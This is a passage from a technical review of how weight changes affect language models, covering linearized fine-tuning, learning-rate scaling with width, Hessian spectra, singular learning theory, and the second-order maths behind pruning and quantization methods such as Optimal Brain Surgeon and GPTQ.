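| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so this result alone does not show that fine-tuning is linear. Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the dot-product formula recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and requiring only half of the improvement is lenient.

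They also proved a theorem that suggests why some tasks failed. If pretrained models come close to solving a prompted task perfectly as they get wider, fine-tuning needs only a small adjustment and becomes linear. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. When the researchers removed the prompts and attached a new output layer instead, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been 3. The training procedure also matters, since fine-tuning on AG News with the optimizer Adam at its best learning rate did not behave linearly, even though the kernel solved the task.

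Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning linear by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. Assuming squared loss and plain gradient descent, they proved a limit on how far the outputs can then differ from the linearized model's. Their main experiments again used RoBERTa-base, but with a different loss and optimizer from the proof, and with LoRA, which freezes each matrix and trains a low-rank addition to it. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.29 and the gap between the two models' outputs from 2.79 to 1.71, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. The lightest penalty reduced the distance to 1.59 but increased the gap to 3.40.

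They also tried to predict results before any fine-tuning from the kernel's condition number, which is roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. A high value means some patterns are much slower to learn than others. When they tuned the same two layers for four tasks, ranking the tasks by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by loss on new data. But the condition number was little help in choosing which weights to tune. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights they tuned, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

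For language models more generally, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but its main directions remain stable, which would mean that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already has. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds a fine-tuning method on the linear formula, but the only proof it cites covers infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and squared loss. The support for pretrained language models is experimental, so the formula predicts the average case and can fail on particular tasks. If the formula held exactly, the effects of two separate fine-tunings would add up, which is an idea behind the task vector experiments described later.

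### How changes add up across a wide layer

Whether a small weight change matters depends on how it lines up with the signals that pass through the layer. Suppose that n signals of size 1 enter a neuron, some positive and some negative, and that every weight changes by ε. If the signs of the changes have nothing to do with the signs of the signals, most of the terms cancel and the neuron's sum shifts by about ε√n. If each change has the same sign as its signal, all the terms add up and the sum shifts by εn. For n = 4,096 the shifts are 64ε and 4,096ε, so the aligned change has 64 times the effect of a random one with entries of the same size. (The earlier comparison of spectral norms gave a factor of about thirty, because it used the input that a random change affects most. A typical input feels only half of that.)

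Gradient steps produce aligned changes. The slope of a neuron's sum with respect to a weight is the signal that the weight multiplies, so a step on one example moves the weights in proportion to that example's signals. Rounding errors are usually unrelated to the signals. At a width of 4,096, a typical starting weight is about 1/64 and a typical sum is about 1. Changing each weight by 1/4,096, or 1.6% of its size, shifts the sum by 1 if the changes are perfectly aligned and by about 0.016 if they are random. Real updates average over many examples and align less than perfectly, so their effect at this width is less than 64 times that of random changes of the same size. Still, fine-tuning can change a network's behaviour much more than rounding does while moving each weight less.

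Maximal update parametrization (μP) uses this arithmetic to set the learning rate so that each training step changes the signals in every layer by about the same amount at any width. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. Since aligned changes add up in proportion to n, the learning rate for the matrices between hidden layers must be proportional to 1/n. A rate of 0.016 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096. μP also scales down the output so that training is rich instead of lazy. Simon and colleagues report that any way of scaling these settings with width fails to train, diverges, or leads to either the lazy limit or the feature-learning limit of μP.

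In practice, μP lets people tune the learning rate on a small model and keep it for a large one. Simon and colleagues reproduce results by Yang and colleagues from 2022 for transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow model would be too high for a wide one. With μP, the best rate stayed almost constant. The rescaled norm of Large and colleagues, described earlier, serves the same purpose.

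Theory does not fully explain why the transfer works so well. The argument concerns infinite width, but engineers train models whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate has already settled at widths small enough to test with little compute. According to Simon and colleagues, studies from 2024 and 2025 give evidence that a few eigenvalue statistics settle quickly under μP and roughly determine the best rate. The method is harder to extend to depth. Theorists can scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. It's not yet clear which limit matters more.

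### Corrections for finite width

Roberts and Yaida, with contributions from Boris Hanin, keep the random starting weights but drop the assumption that the width n is infinite. They write the distribution of trained networks as the infinite-width answer plus a correction proportional to 1/n, a smaller one proportional to 1/n², and so on. The first correction restores effects that are lost at infinite width. It depends on the training algorithm and on the second and third derivatives of the output as well as the first, and it allows the hidden layers to learn features.

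The size of the correction depends on the ratio of the depth L to the width n. In each layer, the average strength of the signal has a random error with variance proportional to 1/n. Each layer passes its error on to the next, which adds its own, so after L layers the total variance is proportional to L/n. When this ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate, but the network does not behave like a deep one. When the ratio is small but not negligible, the first correction should be enough. When it is much larger than 1, the errors dominate, and two networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave very differently.

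The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its ratio of depth to width is 0.008. Each layer contains several matrix multiplications, but counting them separately would still leave the ratio well below 1. Because such ratios are small, Roberts and Yaida expect their first correction to describe most practical networks well. It may still not describe a large language model, because the expansion treats width as the only large number, and the amount of training data is also enormous. Theorists therefore also study joint limits, in which width and data grow together and the result depends on their ratio. Cumulant propagation, which a later section describes, also starts from the statistics of wide random networks and uses them to estimate average outputs.

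### Random networks with pruned or binarized weights

Width theory can also predict the effect of weight changes that don't come from training. In *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Saad (2019) compared a random network with altered copies of itself. In some copies, they removed weights at random and enlarged the rest to preserve the weights' overall strength. In others, they kept only the sign of each weight, so that all weights had the same size. They measured the overlap between the two networks' outputs, each of which is +1 or −1. An overlap of 1 means that all the outputs agree, and 0 means that half of them agree, as expected for two unrelated networks.

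For wide layers, both alterations have the same effect as rotating each neuron's list of weights by an angle. Dropping half of the weights corresponds to 45°. Binarization corresponds to about 37°, as if one had dropped 36% of the weights. Simple formulas then carry the overlap from layer to layer. With hidden neurons that pass on only the sign of their sum, the overlap after each layer is

q_new = (2/π) · arcsin(c · q_old)

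where c is the cosine of the angle. Starting from an overlap of 1, dropping half of the weights gives 0.50 after one layer, then 0.23, 0.10 and 0.047. ReLU has a similar but longer formula.

| Alteration, network of four layers | Overlap with sign neurons | Overlap with ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Drop half of the weights at random | 0.047 | 0.266 |
| Reduce every weight to its sign | 0.081 | 0.353 |

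Li and Saad's simulations of pruning matched the theory closely. Li and Saad also calculated how often a network of limited width departs from the typical result. With 64 neurons per layer and half of the weights removed, the overlap exceeds 0.5 in about 0.055% of sign networks and 3.8% of ReLU networks.

ReLU networks are more robust partly because they compute such simple functions before training. As depth grows, a random ReLU network gives more and more similar outputs for different inputs, so an altered copy can match it more easily. The numbers do not apply to trained networks. Even light random pruning noticeably reduces the overlap in a random network, whereas engineers can often prune trained networks heavily without much damage. This is partly because they choose which weights to remove, and Li and Saad suggest that trained weights are also more redundant. The theory covers neither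 factor because it leaves out training and data.

### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity in the performance of large networks came from experiments. Within a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls as a power law in each of three quantities, the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power spent on training, as long as the other two do not limit performance. For a network with N weights, the loss is proportional to N^(−α). If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights would have 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79 times the loss. Engineers can fit such a curve to small models and use it to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

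Simon and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows why the curve is a power law or what determines the exponent. Some explanations are based on the structure of the data, such as the number of dimensions along which it varies or the way rare skills follow common ones. The architecture and the optimizer may matter too. Infinite-width theory with a fixed amount of data cannot explain the dependence on model size, because the size in that theory is already infinite.

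A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power used in training, without using the values of the weights. Rounding the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, or swapping two of its layers, changes none of these quantities, so the law predicts the same loss even if the model no longer works.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

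Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call "learning mechanics" because it resembles branches of physics. They offer five lines of evidence. First, some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep network without nonlinear steps, for instance, learns the strongest patterns in its data before the weaker ones. Second, they point to limits such as infinite width, and third, to simple laws that hold in experiments, including scaling laws and the "edge of stability", a level of curvature near which training tends to settle. Fourth, they cite μP as evidence that theory can separate the effect of training settings from the effect of network size. Fifth, very different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random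 noise.

These theorists want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than rigorous worst-case bounds, and they expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Their approach is better suited to predicting how a typical training run will go than to predicting the effects of weight changes that someone has chosen to cause harm.

Critics see little connection between this theory and the most capable language models, and think it mostly reproduces facts that experimenters had already found. They accept that μP is useful, but argue that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or derived them from a simple stack of matrices. They also object that the theory does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so auditors could not rely on it alone to check one. Some think the important structure lies in the data, because a network can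 memorize examples with random labels but then learns nothing that applies to new ones. They conclude that no account of the architecture and training method alone can explain why networks generalize.

Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and list it among their open problems. They expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories are already useful for setting learning rates, designing optimizers and tracing a model's outputs back to the training examples that influenced them. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that large networks have been studied only recently and that major sciences have usually needed decades. They also address the objection that AI systems will work out the theory before people do, replying that the people who oversee those systems will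 still need a theory they can follow.

They largely accept what the critics say about particular networks, and compare their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The dispute is therefore mainly about how useful a theory of averages can be, and two of their open problems could help to settle it. One is to predict the exponent of a scaling law before training any models, which no theory can yet do reliably in realistic settings. The other concerns the assumption that a finite network is a less accurate version of an infinite one that needs less computation. Evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be obtained in any other way would refute this assumption.

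## Approximating the loss close to the trained weights

The linear formula in the previous section estimates how a weight change shifts a network's outputs. A linear estimate is not enough for the loss of a trained network, because training has removed most of the loss's slope. The effect of a small weight change on the loss therefore depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upward around the trained weights.

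To derive the standard approximation, move from θ to θ + Δθ in a straight line and let t be the fraction of the way covered. The loss along this line is a function of the single number t. Close to t = 0, any smooth function is roughly its starting value, plus its slope times t, plus half its second derivative times t². Here the slope is g · Δθ, where g is the gradient of the loss, and the second derivative is Δθᵀ H Δθ. Setting t = 1 gives

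ΔL ≈ g · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to weight i changes as weight j increases. The formula ignores terms in the third and higher powers of the weight change, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

Suppose the loss is 50w₁² + ½w₂² and training has reached the minimum, where both weights are zero. The gradient there is zero, and H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A step of 0.1 along w₁ raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same step along w₂ raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less.

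In real networks, steep and flat directions combine changes to many weights. If the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂)², every entry of H is 1. Starting from a minimum, raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.02, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Under the quadratic approximation, movements along different eigenvectors of H change the loss independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness and the full list of eigenvalues the spectrum.

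### Random noise and the worst direction

Now add independent random noise of typical size σ to every weight. The gradient term averages to zero, and so do the products of different weights' changes. Only the squared changes remain, each with an average of σ², so

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² · tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The loss increase from noise therefore depends on the average curvature, while the increase from the most damaging change of a given length depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

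Random noise can raise the loss far less than a move of the same length along a steep direction. Suppose one direction out of a million has curvature 100 and all the others have 0.001. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights a total distance of about 1 and raises the loss by about 0.00055 on average. According to the formula, moving the same distance along the steep direction raises it by 50. A model that tolerates a lot of noise, as in experiments described later, may still lose much of its performance when its weights move in one of a few directions.

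### Working with a matrix too large to store

The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has a Hessian with about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill some 130 million terabytes. But multiplying H by a vector v takes only two gradients:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + δv) − g(θ − δv)] / 2δ

In the first example, with v = (1, 0) and δ = 0.01, the two gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference divided by 0.02 is (100, 0), the first column of H. If δ is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference between the gradients, and if it is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found that the large eigenvalues of a 160-million-weight model stood out clearly only for δ between 0.0001 and 0.001.

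Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. In the example, multiplying (1, 1) by H gives (100, 1), then (10,000, 1), which points almost exactly along the steep direction. The Lanczos method uses all the vectors from these multiplications to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. If the first vector is random, the method also estimates how many eigenvalues lie near any given value.

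Other methods replace H with something simpler. The Gauss–Newton matrix, G, is the curvature that the loss would have if the network's outputs were exactly linear in its weights. Take an output w₁w₂ with weights 2 and 3, a target of 5 and a loss of half the squared error. Then

G = [9 6; 6 4] and H = [9 7; 7 4]

where the semicolons separate the rows. The eigenvalues of G are 13 and 0, and those of H are about 13.9 and −0.9. G never has negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is here and for language models. For language models, G also equals the Fisher matrix. To estimate this matrix, one draws tokens from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of each token's log-probability, and averages the products of every pair of entries.

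G is as large as H, so K-FAC compresses it. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. One matrix describes how the signals entering the layer vary together, and the other describes how the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs vary together. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this reduces the block's 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries to about 34 million.

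Granziol and Juarev measured the error caused by ignoring interactions between layers. In Qwen-0.6B, a model with 28 layers, they multiplied H by a random vector and compared each layer's part of the result with what that layer would produce alone. The error averaged 94%. They conclude that approximations that ignore these interactions can fail catastrophically.

The result matters most for changes coordinated across layers, as in fine-tuning. When a weight change affects a single layer, the interactions between layers drop out of the quadratic formula. They also drop out of the average effect of independent noise, because the trace includes only diagonal entries. A random vector touches all 28 layers, so each layer's own term is only one of 28. If all 28 terms were equally strong, the error would be 98%. The test also used H, whereas K-FAC approximates G.

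### Measured spectra of language models

Meterez, Nair and colleagues made the most detailed measurements in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026). They trained small transformers with 168 million weights, including the token tables, on 3 billion tokens. They ran the Lanczos method for 1,200 steps, which needed about 750 gigabytes of memory per model snapshot. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so 1,200 steps resolve them down to roughly a millionth of the largest.

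In models trained on batches of 1 or 64 text sequences, about 8,000 large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, roughly one for each token in the vocabulary. Their directions lay mostly in the last matrix, which produces the token scores. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail spread evenly over the layers. In G, the tail eigenvalues were roughly proportional to 1/rank, and the ten-millionth was about 80 times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. The shape of the tail hardly depended on the batch size.

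A tail of this shape matters for random noise even though each of its eigenvalues is tiny. With a 1/rank law, the eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to 1 million have about the same sum as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million. So the sharpness, or even the largest few thousand eigenvalues, is not enough to calculate the trace.

Much less is known about the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and Granziol and Juarev did the same for OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model, but both used only about ten Lanczos steps. By the same rule of thumb, ten steps miss all eigenvalues below about a hundredth of the largest. The 120-billion-weight model had large negative eigenvalues, so it was not at a minimum of the loss on the test text. Granziol and Juarev did not know what data OpenAI had used, and they call the plot "only indicative".

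Negative curvature also occurs on the training data. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 snapshots from over 100 training runs of models with 43 to 787 million weights. After the early phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was generally at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues that were much larger relative to the largest positive one in runs with batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences. Both teams rescaled the Hessian to match the optimizer Adam, but their training settings differed, for example in weight decay, so the amount of negative curvature may depend on how a model is trained.

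Meterez and colleagues also tested how long the quadratic formula stays accurate as training continues. At regular points in training, they froze the formula and continued training on it instead of the real loss. They used G in place of H, because a quadratic with negative curvature falls without limit. For a batch of 64 sequences, they measured how long the predicted fall in loss stayed within 10% of the true fall. Predictions that started halfway through training failed almost at once. Those that started at 80% held for a further 5.2% of the training budget, and those that started at 90% held for 8.4%. When the learning rate was constant instead of falling, late predictions were very poor. The test covered only changes made by further training, so it does not show how well the formula predicts the effects of rounding or noise.

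### Sharpness and the learning rate

Sharpness also depends on the step size used in training. If the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. With η = 0.01 and h = 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign but shrinks. With h = 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps w is 117 times as large. The steps start to diverge when h exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

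Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when networks are trained by plain gradient descent on all their data at once, the top eigenvalue typically rises to about this boundary, 2/η, and then hovers there. They called this the edge of stability. The loss goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer periods. The quadratic formula cannot explain why training doesn't diverge, because it treats the curvature as fixed. One explanation is that the third-order terms push the weights towards less curved regions when the jumps grow.

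Halving the learning rate in such a run doubles the sharpness at which the run settles. A difference in sharpness between two networks may therefore reflect only their training settings.

For Adam, the boundary applies to a Hessian rescaled by the size of recent gradients. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the boundary as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ controls how slowly the influence of past gradients decays. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the boundary is 38/η. The unscaled sharpness can keep rising during training, so the boundary does not limit how much a weight change such as rounding can increase the loss.

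Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, devised a way to measure curvature in large models with little compute. They lengthen or shorten a training step until they find the smallest step that raises the loss, which takes five or six evaluations. A shorter step means higher curvature along the direction of training, although the loss may curve more in other directions. They found that curvature increased during training in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion weights. In their smaller runs, curvature fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed.

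They also measured the largest fine-tuning step that does not raise the pretraining loss. Scores on grade-school mathematics were better with steps beyond this limit, and scores on a broad knowledge test were better with steps within it.

Researchers disagree about how common the edge of stability is in language models. Cai and colleagues found it in many runs, but not when the learning rate had become small enough or when the batches were below a certain size. Meterez and colleagues object that the simulations behind this finding ran for at most 50 steps, and that 50 small batches contain too few tokens to reveal an instability. They varied batch size as well as learning rate and kept the number of tokens fixed. In their model, small-batch training was also within a factor of 2 of an edge, but the randomness of the batches mainly determined where that edge was.

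### A first-order score for individual weights

The gradient term matters when the loss is measured on a particular task instead of the training data, because its slopes are then generally not zero. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by

score = −(weight) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

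The score measures how sensitive the loss is to relative changes in a weight. For example, a weight of 2 with a slope of 0.3 has a score of −0.6, so raising it by 1% raises the loss by about 0.006. In the table of three-weight networks near the start, the first and third networks compute the same function with weights of different sizes. Each weight has the same score in both, because when the weight is multiplied by some factor, its slope is divided by the same factor.

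Datta and colleagues set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero in three models of 3 to 12 billion weights. In LLaMA3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 of these weights, or one in two million, reduced performance to near zero on most of the four benchmarks. Removing weights chosen by size alone or slope alone did much less harm. With 8,000 of the extreme-scoring weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered a simple division problem by repeating the name "Greg", but it still solved the problem when the same number of weights were chosen by size or slope.

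Weights with extreme scores, positive or negative, were fragile in this test, but the linear formula did not predict the damage. Under that formula, setting a weight to zero changes the loss by exactly its score, so removing the weights with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss. Instead, removing them destroyed performance, as did removing the weights with the highest scores. The formula holds only for small relative changes, and setting a weight to zero is a change of 100%. The next section covers formulas for pruning and rounding that also use the curvature.

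### When the curvature is zero

If some eigenvalues of H are zero, the quadratic formula gives no increase in loss for moving the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors. The true change depends on higher-order terms and may also be zero. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such cases. It measures the volume of weights around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum, and how fast this volume shrinks as ε does.

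For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. For the loss w₁²w₂², every entry of the Hessian H is zero at the origin, and the loss is zero along both axes. The weights with loss below ε form a cross around the axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε · [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)].

| Allowed loss, ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
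|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Ignoring the logarithm, the first area shrinks like ε and the second like ε^½. In general, the volume shrinks like ε^λ, up to a power of the logarithm, where λ is the local learning coefficient. So λ is 1 in the first example and ½ in the second. With d weights and no zero eigenvalues, λ is d/2 however sharp the minimum is, because sharpness changes the volume only by a constant factor. A lower λ means more of the nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

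The coefficient λ also affects which solutions Bayesian learning prefers. With n training examples, a solution's total penalty is approximately nL + λ ln n, where L is its average loss. For a million examples, a solution whose λ is higher by 10 needs a total loss about 138 lower, or 0.000138 per example, to have the same penalty. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ this way, as a measure of simplicity that decides between solutions with equal loss. Gradient training is not Bayesian inference, so the formula does not directly predict which solution gradient training will find.

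### Estimating the learning coefficient

Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander near their trained values. Each step follows the gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights gently back towards the start. The aim is to visit each nearby setting with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is a chosen constant. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the start)

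In a quadratic bowl, the random movement of the weights raises the loss by the same average amount, 1/(2nβ), in each curved direction, because the weights move less where the curvature is greater. A completely flat direction adds nothing. With d curved directions, the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value.

The main dispute is whether these walks visit nearby weights in the right proportions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that even a network with no nonlinear steps breaks this limit if it has more than one layer. They therefore tested five sampling methods on such linear networks, which have an exact formula for λ, with up to about 100 million weights. The methods recovered real information about λ, and the best one adapted its step size to each weight. This supports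 the estimates for linear networks, but no exact values are known for transformers, so the estimates cannot be checked the same way there.

The theory defines λ at a local minimum, but the negative eigenvalues described above show that language models usually do not reach one in training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of nearby weights at a chosen tolerance instead. This method needs fewer samples and can work far from a minimum. Exact calculation of λ is still limited to simple cases. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) always finishes, but it handles only two weights.

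Hitchcock and Hoogland report that, despite these problems, changes in the estimates have coincided with visible changes in behaviour during training. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that used a refined version of λ to follow how a language model's attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, specialize.

### Susceptibilities

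The same random walks can link parts of a network to patterns in its data. A susceptibility measures how a component, such as an attention head, would respond if one token in one context became slightly more common in the training data. Nobody has to retrain the network to find out, because the response equals a covariance measured along the walk:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here φ measures how much changes to the component's own weights raise the overall loss L, and ℓ is the loss on the chosen token. A negative χ means that when changes to the head raise L, they tend to raise ℓ even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token.

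*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method and used it to identify the heads that continue repeated sequences of text in a 3-million-weight model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied it to 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight model. They gave each token a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and grouped tokens with similar lists. This produced 510 clusters, such as exponents in formulas, the words "True" and "False", and commas in lists of email addresses.

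Half of the clusters matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a 70-million-weight model. The clusters also persisted in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are probably not peculiar to one small network. The clusters show which tokens affect the heads in similar ways, but not what calculation the heads perform. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. All these results rely on the same kind of sampling as the estimates of λ, and nobody has proved that this sampling converges for such networks.

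## Predicting the cost of rounding and pruning weights

Compressing a language model tests the second-order expansion from the previous section. Rounding 8 billion weights from 16 bits each to 4 cuts the storage from 16 gigabytes to 4, but engineers have to choose how to round and estimate how much worse the model will get. Most methods for doing this derive from the expansion and differ mainly in how much of the Hessian H they keep.

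### Deleting one weight

LeCun, Denker and Solla published a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage in 1990. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, which removes the gradient term, and they kept only the diagonal of H. Deleting weight q changes it by −w_q, so the loss rises by

ΔL ≈ ½ H_qq w_q²

By this formula, a large weight can be cheaper to delete than a small one if the loss hardly curves along it.

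Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, keeps the whole Hessian and lets the remaining weights move to make up for the missing one. Among all changes that set weight q to zero, the one that raises the quadratic loss least is

Δθ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹)

and it costs

ΔL ≈ w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose that two weights both equal 1 and that H = [1 0.9; 0.9 1]. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight by 0.9, which reduces the increase in loss to 0.095. This adjustment compensates for most of the deletion because the loss depends almost entirely on the sum of the two weights. For the same reason, deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.9, which is more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone (0.5 + 0.5).

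Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of H, and for an 8-billion-weight model nobody can even store H.

### GPTQ: the same rule, one layer at a time

GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets around this by giving each layer its own small problem. The rounded layer should produce nearly the same output as the original one on a sample of text, the calibration data. Let the columns of X be the signals that enter the layer for n tokens. The layer error is then

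(1/n) ‖ŴX − WX‖² = tr[(Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ], with H = XXᵀ/n

where Ŵ holds the rounded weights. This H describes the layer's inputs and needs no derivatives of the network's loss. The layer error is exactly quadratic, every row of W contributes to it separately, and all rows share the same H. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, H has 16.8 million entries, which a single graphics card can easily hold and invert.

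GPTQ rounds the weights of a row in turn. After each one, it shifts the weights that it has not yet rounded, using the Optimal Brain Surgeon rule with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, writes the value that weight j should have just before its own rounding as

z_j = w_j + Σ_{i<j} (w_i − q_i) U_ij

where q_i is the rounded value of weight i and the numbers U_ij come from the layer's inputs.

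With the same H as before, suppose two weights of 0.4 must be rounded to whole numbers. Plain rounding sets both to 0, for a layer error of 0.608. GPTQ sets the first to 0, then adds 0.9 × 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1, for a layer error of 0.088. But GPTQ changes the weights more, with a total squared change of 0.52 instead of 0.32. The change in the weights and the change in the layer's output are therefore different measures of error, and a method can reduce one while increasing the other.

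*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, collects some guarantees for GPTQ. GPTQ's rule is optimal in both the worst and the average case among methods whose corrections are linear in earlier errors, with coefficients that may depend on H but not on the weights. The proof assumes an unbounded grid of integers, and a counterexample shows that the result can fail on a finite grid. When GPTQ processes the weights in reverse order, it is equivalent to a known algorithm for finding a nearby point in a lattice. That algorithm's error bound then applies to GPTQ, but again only on an unbounded grid, whereas real 4-bit formats have 16 values. Even on an unbounded grid, these results cover the error of one layer's output, not the loss of the model.

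### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, connect the rounding of separate layers to the perplexity of the whole model. For each layer l they define a relative error t_l by

t_l² = (average of ‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖²) / ‖W_l‖²

with Frobenius norms throughout. A value of t_l = 0.1 means that the rounding error is a tenth as long as the layer's own list of weights. If these errors are small enough,

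PPL(new) ≈ PPL(old) + Σ α_l t_l²

where PPL stands for perplexity and α_l is a constant of layer l that does not depend on how anyone rounds it.

The theorem assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the perplexity and that the perplexity has three continuous derivatives near that minimum. It also assumes that, once one rescales each layer by its norm, the Hessian of the perplexity is close to zero between different layers and close to a multiple z_l of the identity matrix within layer l, which means that the perplexity curves about equally in every direction within a layer.

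Under these assumptions, the gradient term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. The terms linking different layers also vanish, and layer l contributes ½z_l · ‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖²/‖W_l‖². Averaged over the rounding, this is ½z_l t_l², so α_l = z_l/2.

Language models do not fit these assumptions well. The previous section described models that were not at a minimum, even on their own training data. Malinovskii and colleagues point out that being away from a minimum does not matter if the rounding is unbiased, meaning that each rounded matrix equals the original on average, because the gradient term then averages to zero. The assumption about the Hessian is harder to defend. They checked it on OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, by computing the Hessian for a few weights from each layer, and found that the diagonal entries clearly dominated. But a small sample can't show whether millions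 of small off-diagonal entries have a large combined effect. The spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured is also far too uneven for a multiple of the identity, whose eigenvalues are all equal.

The formula can still work, because rounding errors often resemble independent noise. For noise of equal size on every weight of a layer, the expected cost depends only on the trace of the Hessian, as the previous section showed, and α_l is then

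α_l = ‖W_l‖² · tr(H_l) / (2d_l)

where H_l is the layer's block of the Hessian and d_l its number of weights. Unequal curvature does no harm here. The assumption of equal curvature is needed for the stronger claim, that α_l stays the same for every method of rounding, including methods whose errors do not look like noise.

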